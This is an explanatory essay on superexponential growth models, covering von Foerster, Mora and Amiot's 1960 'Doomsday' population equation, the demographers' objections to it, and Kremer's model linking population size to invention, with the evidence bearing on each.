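# Historical growth acceleration and the Singularity hypothesis: why the prediction of ever-faster growth was abandoned

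## What does it mean for growth to accelerate toward a singularity?

The singularity hypothesis, as applied to long-run growth, is the idea that the human population or the world economy grows faster the larger it becomes and, if nothing interrupts it, reaches infinite size at a definite date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave the idea its best-known form. It fitted an equation to some two thousand years of population estimates and found that the equation reached infinity in November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a few years, but the idea persisted among researchers who study the economy over very long periods and among people who expect artificial intelligence to speed growth up again.

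### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity grows in a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time in years, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and one growing at 0.1% doubles about every 700. The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.

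Exponential growth has a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time, as with savings at a fixed interest rate. The amount added each year keeps rising, which people often call acceleration, but the growth rate doesn't change. Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises as the quantity rises, so that each doubling tends to come sooner than the last.

Over the very long run, the human population has grown superexponentially. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) reports that the population took more than 1,600 years to grow from about 300 million to 600 million, then 123 years to grow from one billion (in 1804) to two billion (in 1927), and only 47 more years to reach four billion.

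Output follows the same pattern. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates that GWP rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars, or about fifteen and a half doublings. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the latest took 19. The starting figure is rough (4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year), but no plausible correction to it would bring the average doubling time close to 19 years.

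### The equation and its solution

One equation covers both kinds of growth. Write y for the size of the population or the economy, and t for time in years:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount that y gains per year, and s is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect, which determines how strongly the growth rate rises with y.

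If B is 0, then y^B equals 1 at every size, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is called hyperbolic growth, though some writers use the term for any B above 0. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. At B = 0.5, the economy has to quadruple for its growth rate to double. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, Roodman (2020) estimates B at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%.

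A positive B also depends on the assumption that people affect one another, for example by copying each other's inventions. Two towns that each grow by 1% a year still grow by 1% when a census counts them together. The combined population grows faster than the towns would alone only if their inhabitants interact.

Solving the equation takes a single integration. Put everything containing y on one side, which gives y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting size y₀ at time 0. For any B other than 0 the result is:

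y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

When B is positive, the left side is 1/y^B, a number that gets smaller as y gets larger. On the right, the same number starts at some positive value and loses a fixed amount, s·B, every year. A positive number that loses a fixed amount every year eventually hits zero, and this one does so at the date

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

But 1/y^B can reach zero only if y becomes infinite, so y has a finite-time singularity at t_c. Rearranging gives y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B) for t < t_c.

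The date can be calculated from today's growth rate, g. Since g = s·y₀^B, the time left is 1/(B·g). A quantity now growing at 2% a year reaches infinity in 50 years if B is 1, in about 91 years if B is 0.55, and in 500 years if B is 0.1. A smaller B postpones the date, but as Johansen and Sornette point out, any positive B is enough to produce one, so the date disappears only when B is 0.

### How the doublings add up

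Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Suppose B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years. The quantity is then twice as large and its growth rate has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and then 12.5. The quantity reaches four times its starting size by year 150 and eight times by year 175. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before year 200, so the infinite series 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200 years, and the quantity passes every finite value before then. The first ten doublings take 199.8 years, compared with 1,000 years at a constant doubling time of 100 years.

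For other values of B, the quantity at each point in a doubling is twice what it was at the same point in the previous doubling. Its growth rate is therefore 2^B times as high, and the doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. At B = 0.55 that factor is 0.68, so a first doubling of 100 years is followed by doublings of 68, 47, 32 and 22 years, and the full infinite series adds up to about 315 years.

| Scale effect (B) | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | First three doublings, in years | Infinite value in year |
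|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100, 100, 100 | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 100, 93, 87 | 1,493 |
| 0.55 | 68% | 100, 68, 47 | 315 |
| 1 | 50% | 100, 50, 25 | 200 |

In von Foerster and colleagues' version of the rule, the doubling time is always the same fraction of the time left until the growing quantity would become infinite. The fraction is one half when B is 1 and a little under a third when B is 0.55.

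However, a quantity can double faster and faster without ever becoming infinite. Suppose that successive doublings take 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, which is 100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If this pattern continues, the doubling times fall toward zero, but their sum has no limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on feedback loops in AI research, analyses growth of roughly this kind, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size. The result is a double exponential, which eventually exceeds every exponential but never becomes infinite. The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has the same property, as Roodman notes.

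Estimates for the ancient world are so uncertain that doubling times of 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years would be hard to tell from the 100, 68, 47, 32 and 22 years that B = 0.55 produces. Yet only the second series, if continued, leads to a singularity. The historical record can support the claim that growth accelerated, but the prediction that it becomes infinite at a particular date also depends on the choice of equation.

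### Two meanings of "singularity"

In the mathematics above, a singularity is the date at which the solution of an equation becomes infinite. The technological singularity is a different idea, that machines smarter than people will change the world too fast or too deeply to foresee, and it need not involve anything infinite. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Only one of the nine involves progress becoming infinitely fast in a finite time, and Sandberg thought few people, if any, found it plausible. He also complained that the word "singularity" had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

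The link began as a metaphor. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a mechanism in which a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, connected both passages to what he called "the Singularity", but remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

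The two ideas are easy to confuse because Good's loop can follow the same pattern as the growth equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. In it, computers double in speed in two years and then take over the research that makes them faster. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the whole series adds up to four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the series of 100, 50 and 25 years.

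But neither idea implies the other. Machines could overtake people while GWP kept growing at 3% a year, and the 1960 population equation reaches infinity without including machines at all.

### What an infinity in a model is good for

Hardly anyone in this debate expects a population or an economy to become infinite. The economist Robert Solow thought that predicting infinity in finite time discredited a model. In a remark that Roodman quotes, he distinguished a quantity that eventually passes every bound from one that does so "before Christmas". Sandberg found that researchers who publish growth models often avoid the problem by choosing equations that cannot do this. He answered that a simplified model can describe a period accurately and then stop applying.

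That seems right, and it limits what one can infer from the infinity. The equation has to fail before t_c, because by then something it leaves out will have become too large to ignore, but we can't use the equation to work out how long before. Take again the case where B is 1 and the quantity becomes infinite in year 200. The quantity grows 20-fold if the equation holds until year 190, 200-fold if it holds until year 199, and 2,000-fold if it holds until a tenth of a year before t_c.

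Outside knowledge can sometimes show when the equation must break down. Human beings can have children only so fast. If, say, a population cannot double in less than 20 years, the equation with B at 1 must break down at least 40 years before its infinite date, because the doubling time is half of the time left. The limits on output are less obvious. Roodman observes that inventions take time to spread, whereas the equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once. With a delay in the feedback, output becomes very large instead of infinite.

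The equation also doesn't show what comes afterward. Growth might level off, as it does for bacteria in a dish, settle at a constant rate, or reverse. In one of Roodman's simulations, the expanding economy uses up its natural resources and output collapses. Johansen and Sornette go further and interpret a singularity as the sign of an "abrupt change of regime", like a phase transition in physics. The mathematics does imply some change, but not that it must be abrupt. By their own account, the growth rate of world population peaked around 1970, some 80 years before the singular date of 2052 that they derived.

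Population, which the equation was made to predict, began to depart from it early, and did so fairly gradually. According to Roodman, the population growth rate has fallen by about half since its peak. The implications for the economy are less clear, because output also depends on how much each person produces. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* argues that accelerating population growth had been driving the acceleration of the economy, so both ended together, and that machines able to do research might restart economic acceleration. If that is correct, the slowdown removed one link from the feedback loop and left the rest of the reasoning intact. But the loop may never have been as strong as the fitted curves suggested.

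## What did the 1960 "doomsday" paper predict, and on what evidence?

On 4 November 1960, the journal *Science* published the equation that reaches infinity in November 2026, in a paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Its three authors, Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, belonged to the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and none was a demographer. Von Foerster was a leading voice in cybernetics, the study of communication and regulation in machines, organisms and societies, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). He had published on populations of dividing cells the year before, and the *Science* paper treats people just as abstractly, as "elements" that come into existence, last for a time and drop out of the count.

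### Competitors and coalitions

The argument starts with births and deaths. If each member of a population has offspring at a fixed rate and dies at a fixed rate, the population grows at the difference between the two, which the authors called "productivity" (a), and growth is exponential. In nature, crowding usually lowers productivity. Animals compete for the same food, and predators find them more easily. The simplest way to express this is to subtract an amount proportional to the population N:

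a = a₀ − a₁·N

The population then follows the S-shaped logistic curve and stops growing when N reaches a₀/a₁. Von Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that this curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

They doubted that it fits people. Animals that cannot communicate are stuck in a contest in which one's gain is roughly another's loss. People who can communicate form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts like a single player in a two-person game against nature. More people might then make a more capable coalition, which would reduce environmental hazards and raise living standards. So the authors reversed the usual assumption and let productivity rise with numbers:

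a = a₀·N^(1/k)

The exponent 1/k is the scale effect B from the growth equation, and the solution has the same form as before. If τ ("dooms-time") is the number of years left until the infinite date, then

N = K/τ^k

and the growth rate is k/τ. The constant K combines a₀ and k.

The paper's only evidence that coalitions sped up growth is one sentence on the steady build-up of human societies, the growth of cities in recent centuries and the spread of mass communication in recent decades. The authors introduced their equation as a tentative hypothesis and tested it only against population totals. A good fit could show that growth had accelerated as the equation predicted, but not that coalitions were the reason. The economist Michael Kremer later derived a similar equation from inventions instead.

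Other writers had already noticed the acceleration. The French philosopher François Meyer discussed it in his 1947 book *L'accélération évolutive* as part of a general acceleration of evolution. In September 1960, two months before the doomsday paper, the ecologist Edward Deevey published population estimates in *Scientific American* that went back a million years. His chart showed three surges in population, which he linked to toolmaking, farming and industry. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot cited neither man, and their own contribution was a formula that included a date for doomsday.

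### The fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. They discarded any that seemed to be copied from another source, to avoid counting the same guess twice, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. Some estimates came from specialists, including the United Nations and the demographers Alexander Carr-Saunders and Walter Willcox. Others came from encyclopedias, almanacs and a 1906 *Harper's Book of Facts*. The authors then estimated three numbers at once using least squares, which picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data.

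The first was the date at which the population would become infinite, 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. The .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error runs from May 2021 to May 2032, so the fit can't identify the month, let alone the Friday named in the paper's title.

The estimate of K was (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹. If k is simplified to exactly 1, the population multiplied by the years remaining is always about 179 billion. There are 179 million people with 1,000 years left and 1.79 billion with 100 years left.

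The exponent k was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes the scale effect 1.01. That is 1 for practical purposes, so growth is hyperbolic in the strict sense. The method did not force this result, since the authors would have accepted other values of k.

The population estimates deviated from the fitted curve by about 7% (a root-mean-square average, which gives large misses extra weight). That is small given that population rises almost thirtyfold along the curve.

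Under the formula, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left, so the first doubling after the start of 1960 comes by about 1994, the second by 2010 and the third by 2019. The formula implies a growth rate of 1.5% a year for 1960.

### How much could 24 estimates support?

How much a 7% deviation supports the formula depends on how accurate the population estimates are, and the early ones look doubtful. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1. With 24 points and an average deviation of 7%, no single estimate can have been more than about a third away from the curve, so the paper's estimate for the time of Christ was probably no higher than 145 million. Later reconstructions are well above that. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted new curves to modern data from 10,000 BCE onward, and his curve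 for the centuries before 1700 gives about 190 million.

| Date | 1960 formula | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One million years ago | 200,000 | 125,000 (Deevey's estimate) |
| 10,000 BCE | 16 million | 4.5 million (data used by Yakovenko) |
| Year 1 | 95 million | 190 million (Yakovenko's curve) |
| 1693 | 570 million | 580 million (Yakovenko's curve) |

The two curves nearly coincide in 1693 but differ in year 1, so they imply different growth over the seventeen centuries between. The population grew sixfold in that time according to the 1960 formula, but only tripled according to Yakovenko's curve. He found that a single hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits the data well from 1700 to 2000 but not before. He also found that the pace of growth roughly quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. If he is right, von Foerster and colleagues had good evidence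 of hyperbolic growth after 1700 but much weaker evidence of it before then.

They were more confident than this. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the population figures available to him to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, according to them, the margin was about 10 years.

Most of the apparent improvement in the forecasts comes from making them closer to the predicted date. Charlemagne lived more than 1,200 years before it, Elizabeth more than 400 and Napoleon a little over 200. As a share of the time remaining, the error is about a quarter for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, an eighth for Napoleon and about 15% for the authors. The three rulers' hypothetical forecasts also use an equation that the authors chose in 1960 because it fit the data up to that year.

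The authors also reassured readers that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That is correct for time, since 69 years is a small addition to 1,958, but very wrong for population. The fitted curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

They also ran the formula backward, by their own account for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, surprisingly close to Deevey's figure, and a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's date for the origin of the universe. They attributed the second result to their own premise, because communication means less as the number of people shrinks.

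### A thermostat for people

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to influence what they called a heated controversy over population control. Optimists expected food technology to keep up with any number of people, while pessimists expected population growth to outrun it, as Thomas Malthus had warned in 1798. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, because technology had kept pace for 100 generations and they trusted it to do so for at least three more. But without food shortages, they saw nothing else that might stop growth in time, so they predicted that "our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death ..."

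Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought the level hardly mattered and the difficulty was keeping it constant. Births would have to equal deaths, and nobody was proposing to shorten lives. Because there were about twice as many births as deaths in 1960, the birth rate had to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. Delay would make this harder, since the gap between births and deaths was widening.

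The paper is vague about how to get there. It lists ideas that others had put forward, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children and the loss of tax deductions. It then adds space travel, with regrets that the travellers could not have a permit to re-enter. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether the authors had voluntary birth control or coercion in mind. He points out that for some people in the post-war population movement, control meant access to contraception, while others wanted to license childbirth or cut off foreign aid. The text doesn't settle the question, although a tax on third children clearly goes beyond offering contraceptives.

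### What was the joke?

The day in the paper's title, Friday, 13 November 2026, was chosen rather than calculated. According to Yakovenko, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The date is close enough to the fitted 2026.87 that readers could mistake it for a result of the fit.

The squeezing was mostly a joke too, as the formula shows. One year before doomsday it gives 179 billion people, or about 3,400 per square mile of land, a survivable density roughly equal to that of Bangladesh today. It reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the end. Drafts in von Foerster's papers show that the authors first planned to have humanity "choke", and MacEachern finds the published wording clearer and funnier.

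Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician in Austria, kept a straight face about the article. MacEachern writes that he defended it with spirit and never wrote about human demography again, though he did return to the subject at least once, in a 1966 laboratory report called *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*. When the editors of *Science* sent him a joke letter that they planned to print, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise in a hurry when he learned of his mistake.

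The paper's serious argument doesn't depend on the date. Human numbers had been growing faster than exponentially. They had not levelled off at the ceiling biologists usually expect, because people kept raising it. It was therefore a mistake to wait for famine or disease to stop growth, and people would have to regulate their own numbers. The subtitle makes the forecast conditional, with population approaching infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth (2012)* interprets the whole paper as a prediction that the old pattern of growth was about to end. That is a little generous. The 1960 authors did think the pattern couldn't last, but they saw no sign that it would end without deliberate effort, which is why they proposed the peoplo-stat.

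*Time* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to birth control. *The New York Times* also covered the paper, and Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists three cartoons about it by Walt Kelly, who drew the comic strip *Pogo*.

### The demographers object

Scientists were more critical. On 24 March 1961 *Science* printed letters from James Robertson, Victor Bond and Eugene Cronkite, and from W. E. Hutton, W. E. Howland and Marvin Shinbrot, and von Foerster and colleagues replied. Ansley Coale, a leading demographer at Princeton, wrote in June, and they answered with a letter more than twice as long as his. Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), which draws on MacEachern's research, reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous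 and plainly absurd.

IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports the objection that the model neglected practical limits on how fast a population can increase. Even the most fertile societies have only about five births a year for every 100 people, so they would grow by about 5% a year if nobody died. The formula requires faster growth than that from 2007 onward, and 14% a year by 2020, which no amount of cooperation or food could produce. The objection rules out the last two decades of the curve but does not affect its fit to past data.

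The quarrel was also about method. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, traces it to the 1920s, when the biologist Raymond Pearl treated a nation's population as a single organism that grows until it runs short of resources. The statisticians Alfred Lotka and Louis Dublin instead calculated growth from birth and death rates for each age group. In the 1930s the population of the United States grew more slowly than the biologists had predicted, despite plentiful food, and by the Second World War Lotka and Dublin's method had prevailed. To a demographer in 1960, an engineer who fitted one curve to the total population was repeating Pearl's mistake, even though Pearl's curve levelled off and von Foerster's went to infinity. A total contains no information about ages, or about why couples want the number of children they do. Von Foerster and his colleagues could answer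 that forecasts based on birth and death rates also depend on assumptions about what those rates will be.

That seems to have been the issue in their last contribution to *Science*, an April 1962 letter titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from assumed birth and death rates, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The doomsday paper had features of both, since its subtitle was conditional, like a projection, but it gave a date with a margin of error, like a forecast.

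The two camps were closer on policy than their letters suggest. Both Coale and von Foerster wanted to lower birth rates, Coale to reduce poverty and von Foerster to avert the infinite population he warned of. Two years before the doomsday paper, Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover had published a simulation in which halving India's birth rate raised its income per person by 40% over 30 years. Merchant objects that their starting assumptions entirely determined that result.

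After the letters, the formula still appeared in textbooks of ecology and demography, before a committee of the Canadian Parliament in 1963, and in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court in 1971. According to Último Segundo, people kept using it partly because, for a couple of decades, it predicted world population better than most demographers did.

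## Why would a larger population make growth faster?

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that larger populations form more capable coalitions, but they didn't say what the coalitions produce. Some economists thought that larger populations produce more inventions. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer turned this idea into a model with almost the same equation as the doomsday paper. He then tested it on a million years of population estimates and on five regions that rising seas had separated.

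### More people, more inventors

A plough is a rival good, because one farmer's use of it keeps others from using it. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of farmers can rotate their crops, and working out the rotation takes the same effort whether ten farmers adopt it or ten million. Suppose a population doubles and each person is as likely as before to invent something. Twice as many bakers then feed twice as many people, so the amount of bread per person doesn't change, but everyone can use twice as many new ideas.

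William Petty wrote in 1682 that one "ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400. Kuznets (1960) developed this idea in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, which appeared in the same year as the doomsday paper. He assumed, purely for illustration, that 0.05% of people are geniuses and that larger shares are talented or unusually capable. A larger population then has proportionally more people in each group, provided that society educates and equips the additional people as well as the existing ones.

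Kuznets expected discoveries to increase faster than the number of discoverers. Progress in chemistry helps physics, and both help physiology, so a larger group that covers more fields gains more from each. Creative people also benefit from the contact and specialisation that cities allow. He called the argument "venturesome", partly because it implies that a smaller population could not make up the difference by training its members more intensively.

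The economist Julian Simon went further. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of the second edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, he argued that additional people's contributions to knowledge eventually outweigh all the costs of population growth. He counted inventors who weren't scientists, such as two men in Illinois who put a motor on a hand-cranked machine for lifting drywall, and a dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten taxis.

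More people also have to share the same land and minerals, which makes each of them poorer. Eden and Kuruc compare the two effects in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, and note that sharing resources lowers the level of income, while additional innovation raises its growth. A small but lasting effect on growth can eventually outweigh a large effect on the level.

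### Invention under pressure

The Danish economist Ester Boserup concluded in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that farming communities seldom change their techniques unless population growth pressures them to. Farmers with plenty of land can crop a plot briefly and then leave it fallow for many years. As their numbers grow, they shorten the fallow and eventually work the same field every year. Elwell explains in *Ester Boserup on the Evolution of Agriculture* that this produces more food per acre but less per hour of work. Farmers therefore have little reason to do it before land becomes scarce.

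Malthus argued that the food supply limits the population, and Boserup argued that a growing population enlarges the food supply. Ronald Lee combined the two claims in his 1988 model. In the model, technology determines how many people the land can feed, and crowding leads people to improve their technology, so growth accelerates.

Kremer kept the loop but attributed invention to the number of potential inventors rather than to hardship. If hardship makes people inventive, he argued, rising incomes should have slowed invention, but over most of history incomes and the pace of technological change rose together, which is consistent with his explanation. Boserup's mechanism may still explain why farmers adopt laborious methods when they do, even if it explains less about where new ideas come from.

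### Kremer's model, step by step

Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and the amount of land T:

Y = A·p^a·T^(1−a)

The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1 and it drops out, leaving Y = A·p^a. Doubling the population then less than doubles output, because the additional workers crowd onto the same fields. Dividing by p gives income per person:

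y = A·p^(a−1) = A/p^(1−a)

Better technology raises income and a larger population lowers it.

The next step makes the economy Malthusian, meaning that extra output soon becomes extra people. Population rises when income is above some level ȳ and falls when income is below it. That level need not be bare subsistence. For simplicity Kremer lets population adjust at once, so income always equals ȳ, and technology alone determines how many people there are:

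p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−a))

Population therefore grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. If a is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Finally, Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a given percentage. Writing g for research productivity per person,

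growth rate of A = g·p

Putting the last two results together gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1−a)]·p

This is the growth equation with a scale effect of exactly 1, so population growth is hyperbolic. More people have more ideas, those ideas help them produce more food, and the food supports more people.

Growth accelerates only if both halves of the loop hold. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the population would grow exponentially. If families did not turn extra output into extra children, better technology would make people richer instead of more numerous. The exact value of the scale effect matters less. Using a research equation from the economist Charles Jones, Kremer let each invention add a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The scale effect fell to about two-thirds, which is still enough for acceleration.

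Kremer assumed the Malthusian half of the loop. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested it by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Since a dense population might itself produce better technology, they needed a source of technological differences that population could not have caused. They used the date when farming began in each place and, as a source of variation in that date, the number of native wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Better technology and better land went with denser populations but had no statistically significant effect on income per person. The estimated effects on income were about a tenth the size of those on density. This is good support for the Malthusian half, at least until 1500, but it doesn't show that larger populations invent more.

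### A million years of growth rates

If the model is right, a graph of the population growth rate against population should be a straight line through zero. To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BCE, when *Homo erectus* numbered perhaps 125,000, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people. He used Deevey's estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE, then mainly a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and mostly United Nations figures for the twentieth century. This gave him a starting population and an average growth rate for each of 37 periods.

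The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.524 (standard error 0.026), so each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. The line's intercept is not significantly different from zero. Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates among the 37 periods (R² = 0.92).

Kremer checked whether guesses about prehistory had produced the pattern. Leaving out everything before 200 BCE hardly changed the slope, which became 0.537. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the estimates would also tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so a small population seems to grow quickly.

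He also checked the residuals, the gaps between the line and the data. They were larger for short periods, as expected, because a war or an epidemic distorts a ten-year period more than a thousand-year one. After he adjusted for this, they were no larger in early periods than in late ones, and they narrowly passed a strict test for whether they drifted away from the line. Giving long periods more weight left the slope at 0.504 but reduced R² to 0.62. Neighbouring residuals still tended to be similar, possibly because the relationship changed around 200 BCE.

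The line has a high R² but fits the data from the ancient world poorly. Multiplying the slope by the population at various dates gives the growth rates below.

| Period beginning | Population (millions) | Annual growth implied by the slope | Annual growth in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 0.004% | 0.069% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| Year 1 | 170 | 0.089% | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
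| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

In 4000 BCE the population was growing almost twenty times as fast as the slope implies. But the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it barely affects a regression that also has to fit growth of 2% a year in the 1960s.

To address the concern that the trend is purely modern, Kremer averaged population growth over much longer periods. Growth was below 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It therefore accelerated before industrialization, but not in proportion to population. In Kremer's data, the average population was about thirteen times as large in the last period as in the one before, yet it grew only twice as fast. Kremer suggested that the settlement of new land and biological evolution might have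 added to growth in early times. The ancient figures may also be too uncertain to show whether growth was proportional to population.

Kremer's model treats people as equally inventive over the past million years. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that the human braincase grew from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over that time. He added to the model the assumption that a larger population produces more mutations, some of which make people more inventive. In his version, further evolution contributes less and less to the acceleration as the population grows, and population size becomes the main driver, so his objection mostly concerns the distant past.

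More fundamentally, neither the regression nor the doomsday paper's fit can show what caused the acceleration. There is only one world population, so Kremer needed to compare places that had developed separately.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between continents and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. Kremer assumed that these regions started with similar technology and population densities. The larger regions therefore had more people and, according to the model, should have invented more and become more densely populated. Using land area in place of population also avoids a circular argument, because inventions can increase a region's population but not its land area.

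In 1500, just after Columbus, the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians, who were hunter-gatherers, came third. The Tasmanians, according to Kremer, lacked even the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers, fire-making, bone needles and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

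| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | none given |

If technology were unrelated to size, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order, and a 1 in 120 chance for all five. Population density follows the same order, except that Tasmania's may have been higher than Australia's. Kremer attributed this possible exception to the desert that covers much of the mainland.

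The predictions in the last column rest on what Kremer called "heroic assumptions". He gave every region the same land quality and a starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the pace of invention that would bring the Old World to its actual density in 1500. The model then correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change in 11,500 years, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The chosen pace of invention is also more than six times the slope of his regression, and at that pace the Old World's population in the model becomes infinite in about 1573. Kremer could narrow both gaps by assuming a larger starting population, and the gap for the Americas also by treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. Because the results depend so much on the starting figures, they add little support for the model beyond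 what the ranking itself provides.

The ranking is weaker evidence than odds of 1 in 24 suggest, because those odds compare the model only with pure chance. Large landmasses also differ from small ones in other ways and are likely, for instance, to have more wild species worth domesticating. Ashraf and Galor use this difference to explain why some places began farming early. A region could therefore owe its head start to its plants and animals rather than to its number of inventors. With only five cases, one of them uninhabited by 1500, no statistical technique can separate the two explanations.

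Kremer's other examples have a similar problem. Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Ancient Japan also lagged until people arrived from the mainland. Both cases show that isolation holds a society back, but contact with outsiders could matter even if population size didn't.

Archaeologists have also challenged the Tasmanian case. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the island's record contradicts models that tie culture to population. The Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but they went on to make more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes, according to a review described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Kremer mentioned that they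 probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago. He thought a very small population might forget techniques faster than it invents them, but that this mattered little for the world as a whole.

### Do numbers matter outside the model?

Anthropologists have tested a related idea by counting the tools of small societies. Kline and Boyd, in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), found that islands with few people had simpler fishing equipment around the time of early European contact. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) reports that, among 40 farming and herding groups, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of their parts. The risk of food shortages did not explain the differences.

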